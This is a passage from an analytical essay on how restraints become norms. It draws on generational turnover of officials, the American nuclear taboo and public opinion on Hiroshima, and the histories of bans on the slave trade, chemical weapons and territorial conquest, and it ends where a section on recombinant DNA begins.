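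Azoulay and colleagues started with 12,935 elite life scientists, identified from grants, citations, patents, prizes and membership of national academies. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at an average age of 61. For each paper that one of these scientists' laboratories had published in the last five years of the scientist's life, an algorithm used keywords, titles and abstracts to find other papers on similar topics. The researchers treated each set as a small subfield, which gave them 3,076 subfields that had lost an elite scientist.

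For comparison, they used 31,142 subfields around papers by stars who were still alive. They matched these papers to the dead stars' papers by journal, year, number of authors and citations, and matched the stars by age. For example, Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, had published a paper in *Science* in 1998 on how yeast forms spores. They matched it with, among others, a 1998 *Science* paper on the hepatitis C virus whose senior author was alive. Anything that affected biology as a whole should have affected both groups of subfields, so the deaths probably caused any systematic difference that followed them.

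After a star scientist died, her former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison predicted, while scientists who had never worked with her published 8.6% more. The number of these outsiders' papers that ended up among the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%, but the number in the least-cited quarter didn't rise. The outsiders' output kept growing, and within five years it had made up for the co-authors' decline.

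These results support Planck's point that a dominant person can keep new ideas out of a field, but not his point about a new generation. Most of the newcomers had been working on something else, and only about 1% of the papers in these subfields came from people publishing for the first time. The effect was also small when the star died old, which is the case Planck had in mind. The newcomers worked on the field's main questions using newer ideas from elsewhere, and rarely overturned accepted findings.

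The stars had hardly any formal power to keep outsiders away. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review federal research grants, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist on her own ground. Her allies could sometimes keep them out after her death, too. Among the more eminent stars, outsiders published about 14% more where few of the star's collaborators had sat on grant panels, and no more than before where many had. (The second group was small, so its estimate is imprecise.)

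A new minister may likewise change little if her predecessor's deputies stay. But somebody has to appoint an outsider to a ministry, while a biologist can enter a new subfield just by writing a paper. The effect of a death at the top of a government therefore depends heavily on who fills the post.

### The lessons of Munich and Vietnam

Roskin (1974) proposed the best-known generational theory of foreign policy in *From Pearl Harbor to Vietnam*. He argued that American leaders switch between intervening abroad and avoiding intervention roughly every generation. In his account, young people live through a catastrophe and blame it on their elders' policy. They come to power favoring the opposite policy and follow it until it causes another catastrophe. By this account, disappointment with the First World War produced the isolationists of the 1930s, Pearl Harbor discredited them, and the interventionists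 who replaced them failed in Vietnam.

Roskin's best example is John F. Kennedy. Kennedy's undergraduate thesis, published in 1940 as *Why England Slept*, blamed Britain's leaders for failing to arm against Hitler or warn the public about him. As president two decades later, he increased defence spending and the size of the army, and told television viewers during the Cuban missile crisis that the 1930s had taught "a clear lesson". Roskin thinks the events of the 1930s had less effect on Kennedy's predecessor, Dwight Eisenhower, who was 27 years older, because he was already middle-aged. Roskin also writes that few of the older generation remained in government after about twenty years, which fits the arithmetic of turnover, but he did not count how many remained.

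Several of the people in Roskin's account don't fit his theory well. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a leading isolationist, was 57 when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and he wrote that his new convictions took firm form that afternoon. Henry Stimson and Cordell Hull, who ran the War and State Departments during the Second World War, had acquired their interventionist outlook about forty years earlier. They regained influence when events and a sympathetic president made their views useful again. Richard Nixon, whom Roskin credits with the turn away from intervention after Vietnam, was four years older than Kennedy, so the generation that could not learn from Vietnam under his theory was in charge when American policy changed.

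In 1976, Holsti and Rosenau sent a questionnaire to 4,290 American officers, diplomats, executives, journalists, professors and other leaders to measure how far Vietnam had changed their beliefs. *Cold War Axioms in the Post-Vietnam Era* (1978) reports that about 38% of the 2,282 who replied said they had come to favour complete withdrawal from Vietnam after first favouring something else. Some may have misremembered when they turned against an unpopular war, or whether they did. Even so, changes on this scale are hard to reconcile with the idea that leaders' views about force are fixed by the age of 25.

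The leaders' views differed sharply by occupation but much less by age. Among military officers, those who had wanted victory throughout the war outnumbered those who had wanted withdrawal throughout by more than 20 to 1. Among educators, the withdrawal group was larger by 4 to 1. In a separate test of the generational theory, published in 1980, Holsti and Rosenau reported only weak divisions between generations.

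One reason may be that people of the same age experienced the same war differently. A lieutenant in Vietnam and a student protesting at home could both be 22 in 1968 and draw opposite conclusions. *Reflections on the Study of Generations in Politics* traces this idea to Mannheim. It is unclear how much of the occupational gap came from training, though, because people who already trust military force are more likely to become officers.

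Later surveys suggest that generation mattered more, but mainly during the Cold War. DiCicco and Fordham (2018), in *The Things They Carried*, used repeated surveys of American leaders from 1976 to 1996. Age and military service strongly predicted what leaders thought of the Vietnam War. How their opinions of the war had developed then predicted their positions on other Cold War questions, even after controlling for party and ideology. This influence largely disappeared after the Cold War, even on whether to intervene in civil wars, where memories of Vietnam would be most expected to matter.

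So officials can take office with a lesson their generation learned and find that it no longer seems to apply. Party may predict what new officials will do better than generation does. A grant summary for one of the later surveys, on the research database Grantome, describes leaders as split into lasting camps with clear partisan and ideological differences. If so, a change of governing party could alter a ministry's outlook more than a change in the average age of its staff.

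### Gorbachev's appointments

The Soviet Union in the early 1980s had one of the oldest leaderships in the world. Leonid Brezhnev died in office at 75 in November 1982, and the next two leaders, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, had both died by March 1985. Western specialists such as Jerry Hough and Seweryn Bialer had been debating for years what a younger generation would do. Mikhail Gorbachev took over at 54. He had been 24 when Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes in 1956, and many reformers of about his age remembered that speech as the start of their political education.

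Gorbachev quickly brought in new people. In July 1985 he replaced Gromyko with Eduard Shevardnadze, who had almost no diplomatic experience. In early 1986 he made Anatoly Chernyaev his foreign-policy adviser and promoted Alexander Yakovlev to the party secretariat. About two-fifths of the voting members of the Central Committee elected at the party congress that spring were new.

The new leadership developed what it called "new thinking", which held that no country could make itself safe by making others feel threatened, and that nobody could win a nuclear war. In 1987 Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating a class of nuclear missiles, and the next year he announced a cut of 500,000 troops. His predecessors had sent the army into Hungary and Czechoslovakia, but in 1989 he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall without doing so. The Soviet Union had accepted new restraints on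 its use of force in four years, far too quickly for cohort replacement among its public to have been the cause.

It is less clear that Gorbachev's generation was the cause. Chernyaev and Yakovlev were older than he was, and both had fought in the Second World War. Yakovlev had spent ten years as ambassador to Canada, in effect exiled there after he wrote an article that angered party conservatives. Like Stimson and Hull, they already held views that a new leader found useful.

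Scholars also disagree about whether new people mattered more than new circumstances. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth stress that the Soviet economy had stagnated, the army and the empire were expensive, and the country was falling behind in technology. On this view, almost any leader would have had to retreat. Robert English replies that economic trouble did not have to lead to a peaceful retreat, and that the reformers' ideas, developed over decades, shaped the leadership's response.

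The 1985 handover from Chernenko to Gorbachev is a rough test of whether new people are enough to change policy, since the economy was no different in April than it had been in February. If they were enough, policy should have changed soon afterwards. Some of it did, but Soviet troops kept fighting in Afghanistan until early 1989, and Gorbachev made his largest concessions after oil prices collapsed in 1986. Circumstances also affect who gets appointed, because a Politburo satisfied with the economy might have chosen another old man. Most likely, economic decline made some retreat hard to avoid, and Gorbachev and the people he chose made it faster and more peaceful than it had to be.

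The attempted coup of August 1991 is evidence against a purely generational explanation. Eight officials tried to seize power and stop the reforms. Three of them, including the vice-president and the prime minister, were six years younger than Gorbachev. He had put those two in office within the previous nine months, and had also chosen two other plotters, the defence minister and the head of the KGB.

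### When new officials are enough, and for how long

Replacing officials can substitute for waiting for the public's views to change when a few people control the decision, the leader who appoints them wants the restraint, enough qualified people already believe in it, and the public will go along or can't object. Gorbachev had all of these advantages in 1985, including a political system without competitive elections. The decision to use nuclear weapons is also up to very few people. But footbinding depended on mothers in many households, so a Chinese emperor could have appointed reformers to every ministry without changing the practice.

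In a democracy, voters can remove the leader who makes the appointments. The minister who appointed only supporters of a restraint raised support for it from 30% to 65% in three and a half years. If her successor appoints only opponents, support falls to about 33% in the next three and a half years, again without anyone changing their mind. The restraint may have looked well established at the handover, because most officials sincerely believed in it. But the ministry had not lastingly internalized the restraint if its survival depended on who made the next appointments.

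Some decisions are hard to reverse. By the time of the 1991 coup, the Warsaw Pact had dissolved and Soviet troops had left Hungary and Czechoslovakia. The plotters would have found it very difficult to restore the old policy there even if they had held power for more than three days.

Long tenure also slows reversal. If officials stay for ten years on average instead of five, a hostile minister needs seven years to replace half of them, but so does a sympathetic one. Security of tenure protects whatever views the incumbents hold, as Gromyko's 28 years in office illustrate.

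## How long the norm against using nuclear weapons took to form

Control of American nuclear weapons passed from Harry Truman to Dwight Eisenhower to John F. Kennedy within sixteen years, and each administration treated them differently. By the Gulf War of 1991, the country's most senior officials barely discussed using them, even though the war was large and Iraq had none. Tannenwald (2005) calls the result a nuclear taboo in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, the best-known account of the change. She means a shared belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong, which she distinguishes from the fact that nobody has used them since 1945. The taboo is not a law, since the World Court declined in 1996 to rule out every use and the nuclear powers have never accepted a general ban.

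### From Hiroshima to the missile crisis

In August 1945 the bomb carried no special stigma. American leaders saw Hiroshima and Nagasaki as a continuation of their bombing campaign. The firebombing of Tokyo in March had killed 80,000 to 100,000 people, at least as many as died immediately at Hiroshima. The few early protests came from pacifists, some church leaders and some of the scientists. Officials worried, however, that reports of radiation sickness would make people compare the bomb to poison gas, and the War Department played the reports down.

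Truman was the first to treat the bomb as different from other weapons. The day after Nagasaki, after seeing reports and photographs, he ordered a halt to further atomic attacks and told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. In 1946 he gave custody of the weapons to a new civilian agency instead of the military, and kept the decision to use them for the president alone. In 1948 a United Nations commission put atomic bombs in a new category, "weapons of mass destruction". But Truman also began an enormous build-up, so he left his successor both a large arsenal and rules that treated it as exceptional.

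Eisenhower's government tried to stop treating nuclear weapons as an exception. In October 1953 his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told the National Security Council that they somehow had to remove the "taboo" on using them. That month the government approved a policy that nuclear weapons should be "as available for use as other munitions". The army, navy and air force built small "tactical" nuclear weapons into their plans, and in December 1954 NATO decided to prepare to use them first if the Soviet Union attacked with conventional forces. For about five years Dulles argued in speeches and articles that the line between nuclear and conventional weapons was false.

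Public opinion was turning against nuclear weapons. An American hydrogen-bomb test in 1954 set off a protest movement in North America, Western Europe and Japan, which grew stronger with the discovery of radioactive strontium in animal bones and milk. By the mid-1950s, polls showed that most Americans supported not using nuclear weapons first. Dulles conceded in May 1957 that the world was not ready to accept their use in local wars, though he still expected that to change. A year later Eisenhower told advisers who were enthusiastic about new warheads that world opinion was more powerful. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended testing in 1958.

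Neither Eisenhower nor Dulles had come to think nuclear use was wrong. They complied with a norm they would have preferred to abolish, and they said so in private, which is unusually good evidence that the norm existed. Tannenwald ends this first stage with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

### From the missile crisis to the Gulf War

Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, did personally object to using nuclear weapons. McNamara later said that he had privately advised both Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson never to use them first, although NATO's official strategy threatened to do so. When discussing military options in Vietnam in 1964, he could not imagine a case in which anyone would consider nuclear weapons. In early 1968, General William Westmoreland set up a secret group to study nuclear options for relieving the besieged marines at Khe Sanh,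 but Washington shut it down for fear of a leak.

Over the next two decades the taboo spread into treaties and procedures. The United States accepted its first legal limit on nuclear use in the late 1960s, when it agreed to respect a nuclear-free zone in Latin America, and in 1978 it promised not to attack most countries that had no nuclear weapons. It also gave up projects that would have blurred the line between nuclear and ordinary explosives. In 1974 officials abandoned plans to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions, partly because the work would have made people used to them. President Carter shelved the neutron bomb, which does less blast damage than an ordinary warhead, after protesters objected that it would make nuclear war easier to start. Fear of destruction alone does not easily explain these decisions.

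Officials had accepted the taboo unevenly by the time Richard Nixon became president. In 1968 a group of elder statesmen advising Johnson called atomic weapons in Vietnam "unthinkable". The next year Nixon's staff prepared a huge offensive against North Vietnam that may have included nuclear strikes on supply routes. Nixon cancelled it after mass protests against the war. Tannenwald concludes that he probably did not share the taboo, but was constrained by the many people who did.

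Tannenwald's *The 1991 Gulf War* (2007) and an earlier article, *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999), use the war over Kuwait to test whether Americans had come to take not using nuclear weapons for granted. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, had used chemical weapons and could not strike back with nuclear ones. Its troops were massed in open desert, where a small nuclear weapon could have destroyed them without killing many civilians. Yet when the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, asked about nuclear options, General Colin Powell told him not even to think about them. A White House official said that, as far as he knew, the question never came up during the crisis.

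Tannenwald concedes that the 1991 Gulf War may not be a good test, because the American side was never in serious trouble. She replies that the United States had such strong conventional forces partly because earlier governments had stopped regarding nuclear weapons as usable. That is plausible, but it means that the decision of 1991 was easy because of restraint in the 1960s, and a president who was losing might have taken longer to rule out nuclear weapons. Another difficulty is that Cheney asked about nuclear options, military planners studied nuclear replies to a chemical attack, and President George H. W. Bush decided in December 1990 that he would not order one. He would not have needed to make that decision if the norm had been so fully internalized that using nuclear weapons never occurred to anyone.

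### What took time and what took new people

Tannenwald identifies four pathways by which the taboo developed. They run on different clocks.

| Pathway | Example | What it mainly needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure from society | Protests against nuclear tests, 1954–63 | Several years of campaigning |
| Power politics | Soviet calls to ban the weapons | A rival with something to gain |
| Individual decision-makers | Truman, McNamara, Rusk | A change of mind, or a change of officials |
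| Repeated non-use | Korea, Vietnam | Time, and occasions to refrain |

Protest worked within a decade of Hiroshima. If about one adult in sixty is new to the electorate each year, only about one in six had joined it by then. Most of the Americans who opposed first use in the mid-1950s must therefore have been adults in 1945, and many had probably approved of the bombing. They need not have changed their minds about it, because someone can approve of a strike that seemed to end a terrible war and still not want her government to start the next war with a nuclear strike. By then they had also learned about fallout, and a second country had acquired the bomb.

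The Soviet pathway was quicker still. Moscow called for a ban throughout the 1940s and 1950s, while building its own arsenal, because NATO relied on nuclear weapons more heavily than the Soviet Union did. The campaign was useful whether or not Soviet leaders believed in the norm. According to Tannenwald, the communist-led Stockholm petition of 1950 collected 500 million signatures.

Turnover mattered most at the top. Truman changed his mind about further bombing within days, but Eisenhower and Dulles did not change theirs in eight years, and official policy moved only when other people took over. Generational difference does not explain this shift well. Eisenhower was 54 when the bomb fell on Hiroshima and Kennedy was 28, but McNamara was 29 and Rusk was 36, both past their formative years, and nobody of any age had grown up with a nuclear taboo. Kennedy's election brought in people whose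 convictions differed from Dulles's, and crises over Berlin and Cuba then gave them reasons to hold those convictions more strongly.

The Gulf War fits the generational account better. Officials usually take office about thirty years after forming their views, so a norm that prevailed around 1960 should predominate among them around 1990. Powell was 8 when the war with Japan ended and Cheney was 4, so both reached adulthood as the taboo was taking hold. But Bush was a 21-year-old naval pilot in 1945, and Rusk and McNamara had reached much the same conclusion as Powell 25 years before him. A new generation may have made the refusal to use nuclear weapons more automatic, but officials had refused without that change.

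### Schelling's accumulated tradition

The economist Thomas Schelling thought the fourth pathway was the most valuable. He was struck by a September 1964 speech in which Johnson said that there was no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon, and that no nation had used the atom against another for "19 peril-filled years". Schelling saw those years as an investment, because each crisis that passed without a nuclear strike made a later strike a bigger step, whatever the reasons for refraining had been. Truman may have held back in Korea because he had too few bombs or feared a wider war, but later presidents inherited the precedent without his reasons for it.

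A simple rule of probability shows how a record can build expectations by itself. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that something will happen next year as

(years in which it has happened + 1) / (years observed + 2)

After nineteen years of non-use the estimate is 1/21, or about 5%. After eighty it is 1/82, or about 1.2%. An observer who knew nothing about morality or deterrence would have become steadily more confident that nobody was about to use a nuclear weapon, and a government that shares this confidence has less reason to plan for striking first. (The rule treats every year alike, whereas a quiet year says much less about restraint than a year like 1962.)

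The rule leaves out how one government's use of nuclear weapons might influence others. After eighty years of restraint, one use would raise its estimate only to about 2.4%. Schelling feared a larger effect, because governments watch each other and a strike that won a war easily might persuade others to copy it. He acknowledged that horror at the strike might instead renew the restraint. He said we don't know whether Israel would have held back in 1973, or the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, if Nixon had used even a few nuclear weapons in Vietnam.

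The political scientist Scott Sagan puts more weight on such fears about precedent than on morality, and prefers to speak of a "tradition" of non-use. He distinguishes a taboo, which survives violations, from a tradition, which one violation can easily break. Tannenwald, the main defender of the taboo view, replies that leaders talked about a taboo and felt bound by one. But she grants that it is more fragile than the incest taboo, because a nuclear strike would be public and there are few states to uphold the rule afterwards.

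### How Americans judge Hiroshima

If cohort replacement strengthened the taboo, approval of the 1945 bombings should have fallen as the wartime generation died, and it appears to have done so. According to Pew Research Center's *80 years later, Americans have mixed views* (2025), 85% of Americans approved in 1945 and 53% in 1990, while 35% called the bombings justified in 2025. In the 2025 survey, 48% of people aged 65 and over called them justified, compared with 27% of those under 30.

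But the dates don't fit steady replacement very well. Suppose that one adult in sixty is replaced each year and that nobody changes their mind. By 1990 a quarter of the adults of 1945 are left, and 85% of them still approve, so about 42% of the newer adults must approve to give the observed total of 53%. By 2005 the last of the older group have died, and approval should have fallen to 42%. But four Gallup surveys between 1991 and 2005 found it between 53% and 59%, and Pew found 56% in 2015. Either later cohorts were more approving than earlier ones, which would be odd if the taboo was deepening, or many people changed their minds before 1990 and then stopped.

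The drop since 2015 is also smaller than it looks, because Pew offered a "not sure" option for the first time in 2025, and a third of respondents chose it. Among people who gave an opinion, the share calling the bombings justified fell from 62% to 53%. Wording greatly affects answers on this subject. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports a question, asked in both 1945 and 2015, that also let respondents choose to drop no bomb or to demonstrate one first over an unpopulated area.

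| Year | Question | Share backing the bombings |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | Approve or disapprove | 85% |
| 1945 | Four options | 76% |
| 1990 | Approve or disapprove | 53% |
| 2015 | Justified or not | 56% |
| 2015 | "The right thing to do" | 46% |
| 2015 | Four options | 31% |
| 2025 | Justified, not justified or not sure | 35% |

The three results from 2015 differ by 25 points, more than the apparent decline over the following decade. The most useful comparison keeps the wording constant. Between 1945 and 2015, the share who wanted to drop both bombs fell from 53.5% to 28.5%, and the share who wished Truman had quickly dropped many more before Japan could surrender fell from 22.7% to 2.9%. Support for a demonstration rose from 13.8% to 31.6%, and opposition to using the bomb at all rose from 4.5% to 14.4%. The share who chose none of the four options also grew, from about 6% to 23%.

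One survey can't show whether the 2025 gap in approval between old and young comes from age or birth year. If it comes entirely from birth year, generational replacement would lower approval by about a third of a percentage point a year. The gap is smaller than the one between men (51%) and women (20%), which is unrelated to birth year.

Judging the bombings of 1945 is different from refusing to use nuclear weapons now. Approval in 1945 drew on anger about Pearl Harbor and racism towards the Japanese, and some of the decline since then probably reflects friendlier feelings about Japan. A person might condemn Hiroshima because she thinks Japan was about to surrender, yet favour a nuclear strike on an enemy that isn't. Another might defend Truman but oppose any use today, now that nine countries have the weapons. Respondents in these polls also aren't asked how many American soldiers they would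 give up to spare a foreign city, so they can disapprove without weighing that loss.

### Experiments on present-day use

Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, asked Americans to choose between conventional and nuclear missiles for a hypothetical attack on a remote laboratory where al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb. The researchers gave different groups different odds that each kind of missile would succeed. Only about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when the odds were equal, but about half did when it was twice as likely to succeed as the conventional one.

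Press and colleagues conclude that the public has only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons, and that its attitudes depend mostly on the weapons' military usefulness. People who follow a taboo should not respond much to the odds of success. Those who did object worried mainly about setting a precedent that others might follow against the United States or its allies.

Sagan and Valentino then devised a harder test of the norm, closer to the choice Truman faced. In July 2015 they asked a national sample to imagine a war with Iran and choose between a ground invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers and a nuclear attack on an Iranian city. About 60% approved of the nuclear attack, even in a version in which it killed two million civilians. Sagan, Valentino and Janina Dill later found broadly similar attitudes in Britain, France and Israel. *When Foreign Countries Push the Button*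 (Schwartz 2024) reports three such experiments in the United States and one in India, which varied the country that fired the weapon. Support was high in all four, and respondents judged an ally's nuclear strike no more harshly than their own government's.

Other results are more encouraging. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated one of the American experiments with added questions about ethics and international law, and found that norms against targeting civilians did restrain respondents. Support also falls when researchers describe the effects on civilians in vivid detail. Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco found that Russians were more likely to disapprove of a nuclear attack than a conventional one in a war with NATO over the Baltic states. Schwartz notes that this is a fairly easy test, since NATO could retaliate with nuclear weapons and respondents might have objected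 only out of self-preservation.

Two recent American studies help show what the objections consist of. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* describes one in which Sagan and Valentino (2025) gave people arguments on both sides, as they would hear in a real crisis. Counterarguments cancelled out most of the effects these arguments had. The warning that an American strike would encourage others to use nuclear weapons remained persuasive, while moral and legal arguments had much less effect. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports on experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, in which people who opposed nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as the projected number of American soldiers killed rose.

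Someone who drops her opposition to a nuclear strike when the stakes are high enough is weighing consequences, so she has not internalized the norm. But the consequence the public finds most persuasive is the precedent a strike would set, and concern for precedent is also what gives Schelling's tradition of non-use its value. Many Americans seem to want to preserve the record of non-use because it protects them. That motive could restrain a government for a long time even if no one regarded a nuclear strike as unthinkable.

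None of these experiments shows that the taboo has eroded, because nobody ran the same experiment in 1960 or 1985 for comparison. A majority opposed first use in the 1950s, but the questions they answered didn't mention dead soldiers, so the public of that time might have reacted to the Iran scenario as today's respondents did.

Goddard and Larkin (2025) argue in *Nuclear Shibboleths* that the debate rests on too simple a choice between self-interest and morality. Self-interest can restrain a government because nuclear war would be so destructive, or because the government believes an enemy's threat to retaliate. Moral restraint can come from a belief that the weapons are wrong in themselves (the taboo in the strict sense), or from a belief that killing civilians is wrong. These reasons usually all favor restraint, but they would lead to different decisions about accurate low-yield warheads.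 Someone who objects only to the scale of destruction, or only to civilian deaths, might accept a small warhead aimed at an isolated bunker. Someone who believes the weapons are wrong in themselves would still refuse, and a government that fears retaliation should too.

They also object that both the experiments and the older work on the taboo treat a norm as a fixed constraint that is either strong or weak. In a real crisis, politicians would argue about what the norm requires, and could present a precise nuclear strike as the humane choice. A survey that gives people a finished scenario leaves out this argument. The 2025 experiment with competing arguments partly answers the objection, though strangers reading short messages are still in a very different position from a president's advisers arguing in a crisis.

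### Fifteen years, forty-five years, or not yet

The answer to how long the norm took depends on whose acceptance counts, and how much of it.

| Reading | When it was reached | Years after 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| The norm constrains leaders who dislike it, and prevails over rival views | About 1960 | About 15 |
| Senior American officials largely take non-use for granted | About 1990 | About 45 |
| The public refuses even when a nuclear strike would save many of its own soldiers | Not yet | More than 80 |

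The fifteen-year figure has the best evidence, because it comes from records of officials who wanted to use nuclear weapons as ordinary weapons but judged the consequences too serious. It measures how long the norm took to become strong enough to make officials comply. The forty-five-year figure is closer to measuring internalization, but it rests heavily on one war that the United States was winning. Public opinion experiments put people under more pressure, but only in hypothetical scenarios, and the president doesn't need majority support to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Historical war games suggest that experienced players worried about retaliation and about looking like warmongers, which ordinary respondents may not consider unless reminded.

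Officials may therefore hold the taboo more firmly than the people who elect them, the reverse of the situation in 1955. If so, the restraint depends on who gets appointed, and a president who chose advisers like Dulles could weaken it much faster than it formed.

All three figures are also for the United States. The Soviet Union promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, Russia dropped the promise in 1993, and Vladimir Putin has used nuclear threats since 2022 to discourage Western support for Ukraine. India made a similar promise in 1999, a year after its nuclear tests, but in 2003 it reserved the right to answer chemical or biological attacks with nuclear weapons. Pakistan, whose conventional forces are much weaker, rejected India's proposal that both countries renounce first use.

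## How long other restraints on weapons, conquest and research took

American leaders who disliked the norm against using nuclear weapons were complying with it within about fifteen years, but one norm isn't enough to tell whether that is fast. The table shows how long five other restraints took, counting from when an organized group or a prominent person first pressed for a rule. Broad adoption means that most of the governments or scientists concerned, including nearly all the powerful ones, had accepted the rule on paper. A hard test is an occasion when someone bound by the rule stood to gain a good deal by breaking it.

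| Restraint | First serious advocacy | First binding rule | Broad adoption on paper | Years from advocacy to adoption | First costly test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the Atlantic slave trade | 1787 | 1792 | 1836 | 49 | 1808: Britain mostly passed; 1820: Spain failed |
| Not using chemical weapons | 1874 | 1899 | 1907 | 33 | 1915: Germany failed, then others |
| Not taking territory by force | 1918 | 1920 | 1929 | 11 | 1931: Japan failed |
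| Limits on recombinant DNA research | 1971 | 1976 | 1974 | 3 | 1977: one laboratory failed |
| No heritable genome editing | 1982 | 1990 | By 2020 | At most 38 | 2018: one scientist failed |

Several of these dates are judgement calls. Even so, the two rows about war show that signatures are a poor guide to what governments will do. Most great powers accepted the ban on gas and then used gas eight years later, and one signatory broke the ban on conquest after two years.

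### The slave trade

People had condemned the slave trade long before anyone organized against it. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, a historian of abolition describes people who were horrified when they learned about the trade and then did nothing. This section therefore counts from 1787, when campaigners in London founded a society to abolish the trade. Denmark legislated first, in 1792, although the minister behind the decree was the largest slave owner in the Danish West Indies. The Danish government expected Britain and France to abolish the trade soon and then pressure smaller countries.

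The British House of Commons rejected abolition of the slave trade by 163 votes to 88 in 1791 and approved it by 283 to 16 in 1807. Support among those voting rose from 35% to 95% in sixteen years. Even if half the members had been new and every new member had favoured abolition, support would have reached only about 68%. Many members must have changed their minds, or at least stayed away because they expected to lose.

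Ending other countries' slave trade took much longer and depended mainly on enforcement by a strong state. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, observe that states almost never pursue moral goals that require them to sacrifice significant income, lives or security, which makes Britain's sixty-year campaign a rare exception. At its peak, around 1850, the campaign occupied over 14% of the Royal Navy's fleet, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). The patrols captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, but they reduced the trade only modestly. Courts with judges from several countries heard more than 600 cases, according to Stanford Law School's *The Slave Trade and the Origins of International Human Rights Law*. The United States had banned its own trade from 1808 but declined to join these courts until the Civil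 War, when Lincoln's government had reason to want British goodwill (dates from the Federal Judicial Center's *Mixed Slave-Trade Courts, 1862-1870*).

Brazil outlawed the import of slaves in 1831, largely to satisfy Britain, and then imported several hundred thousand more. In 1850, after British warships had attacked slave ships in its harbours, it passed a law that it enforced. By then, nearly 80% of slave voyages sailed under Brazilian or Portuguese flags, so the Brazilian law did more to reduce the trade than British patrols had. The last regular traffic, to Cuba, ended around 1867, eighty years after the campaign against the trade began.

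There is little evidence that Brazil and Spain internalized the norm in those years, because both gave way to pressure. The evidence is better for Britain, which kept paying for the patrols for decades, but even there the norm was narrow. Martinez points out in *Slave Trade on Trial* that the British and Americans treated the trade and slavery as separate questions. President Jefferson, who owned slaves, condemned the trade in 1806 as a violation of human rights. Eighty years was also long enough for generational turnover to contribute, but its effect is impossible to measure because nobody polled Brazilian planters.

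### Chemical weapons

A conference in Brussels drafted a ban on poisoned weapons in 1874, but no government ratified it. In 1899, governments meeting at The Hague agreed not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread poisonous gas. Britain joined in 1907, which left the United States as the only great power that had not joined. In April 1915, German troops at Ypres opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it to the French lines. German officials argued that a cylinder was not a projectile. Britain and France soon used gas too. By the end of the war, gas had killed roughly 90,000 soldiers.

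The horror of gas warfare in the First World War led to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of gas but not its manufacture. Many governments joined on the condition that they could retaliate in kind. Italy then used mustard gas in Ethiopia and Japan used gas in China, both against enemies who could not retaliate in kind. Germany and Britain could do so, and both held back from using gas on the battlefield throughout the Second World War. Moral revulsion cannot explain the German restraint, since the same government was murdering people by the million in gas chambers. In July 1944, Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to study gas attacks on Germany and told them to leave morality out of it. They advised against the attacks, partly because Germany could retaliate.

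Iraq used gas against Iran in the 1980s and against its own Kurdish citizens in 1988, and other governments did little about it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, banned possession as well as use and set up inspections. Nearly every country has joined. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. International investigators later found that Syrian forces had used sarin and chlorine after it joined. Syria denied this, and Russia denies American, Dutch and German accusations that it has used a choking agent in Ukraine.

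War, fear of retaliation and law have all changed the norm against using gas, which has been recovering from violations for more than a century. The best evidence that it has been internalized is that most armies no longer stock gas or plan to use it. However, gas does little against troops with masks and protective suits, so most of these armies gave up a weapon of limited use to them. Governments that have used gas since 1925 have mostly used it against people without such protection, when the norm was most needed to restrain them.

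### Territorial conquest

Until the First World War, a government that conquered a province could expect others to recognize it as the new owner. In January 1918, President Wilson proposed that states guarantee each other's territory, and the League of Nations made this an obligation in 1920. Japan, Italy and Germany all signed the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, which renounced war as an instrument of policy and took effect in 1929. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, and Germany later conquered most of Europe.

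The rule became effective only after the Second World War, when the United Nations Charter restated it and the United States, by then the strongest power, usually supported it. Iraq annexed Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out within seven months. Hanania (2013), in *Norms Governing the Interstate Use of Force*, argued that most states refrain from such invasions because their leaders and populations have internalized the idea that invading is immoral. He wrote that no state had taken territory from another by force since 1976, but Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

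Hanania's record of nearly four decades was accurate but weaker evidence of internalization than it looked. Most governments had no neighbour whose land they both wanted and could easily take. Those that did could expect punishment, given what had happened over Kuwait. Hanania acknowledges at least 690 overt foreign military interventions between 1945 and 1996, so governments still used force, though they no longer kept the land.

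Generational turnover explains the norm against conquest poorly. The men who wrote the UN Charter grew up when conquest was lawful, and two world wars changed the rule during their careers. Vladimir Putin, born in 1952, has lived his whole life under the new rule, yet he has annexed Ukrainian territory.

Whether the norm erodes further may depend less on Russia than on how other governments respond. Scholars cited in the National Intelligence Council's *The Future of International Norms* argue that norms are more likely to decay when other governments fail to condemn a violation than when the violation occurs. In October 2022, 143 states voted in the UN General Assembly to condemn Russia's annexation of four more Ukrainian regions. In February 2025, a resolution supporting Ukraine's territorial integrity won only 93 votes, and the United States voted against it. The texts differed, so the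 drop is an imperfect measure of weakening condemnation. A month earlier, Donald Trump had declined to rule out taking Greenland by force. American presidents had not treated taking territory by force as an option for decades, and the return of such an option is the first item on Kutz's list of signs that a norm is dying.

### Recombinant DNA

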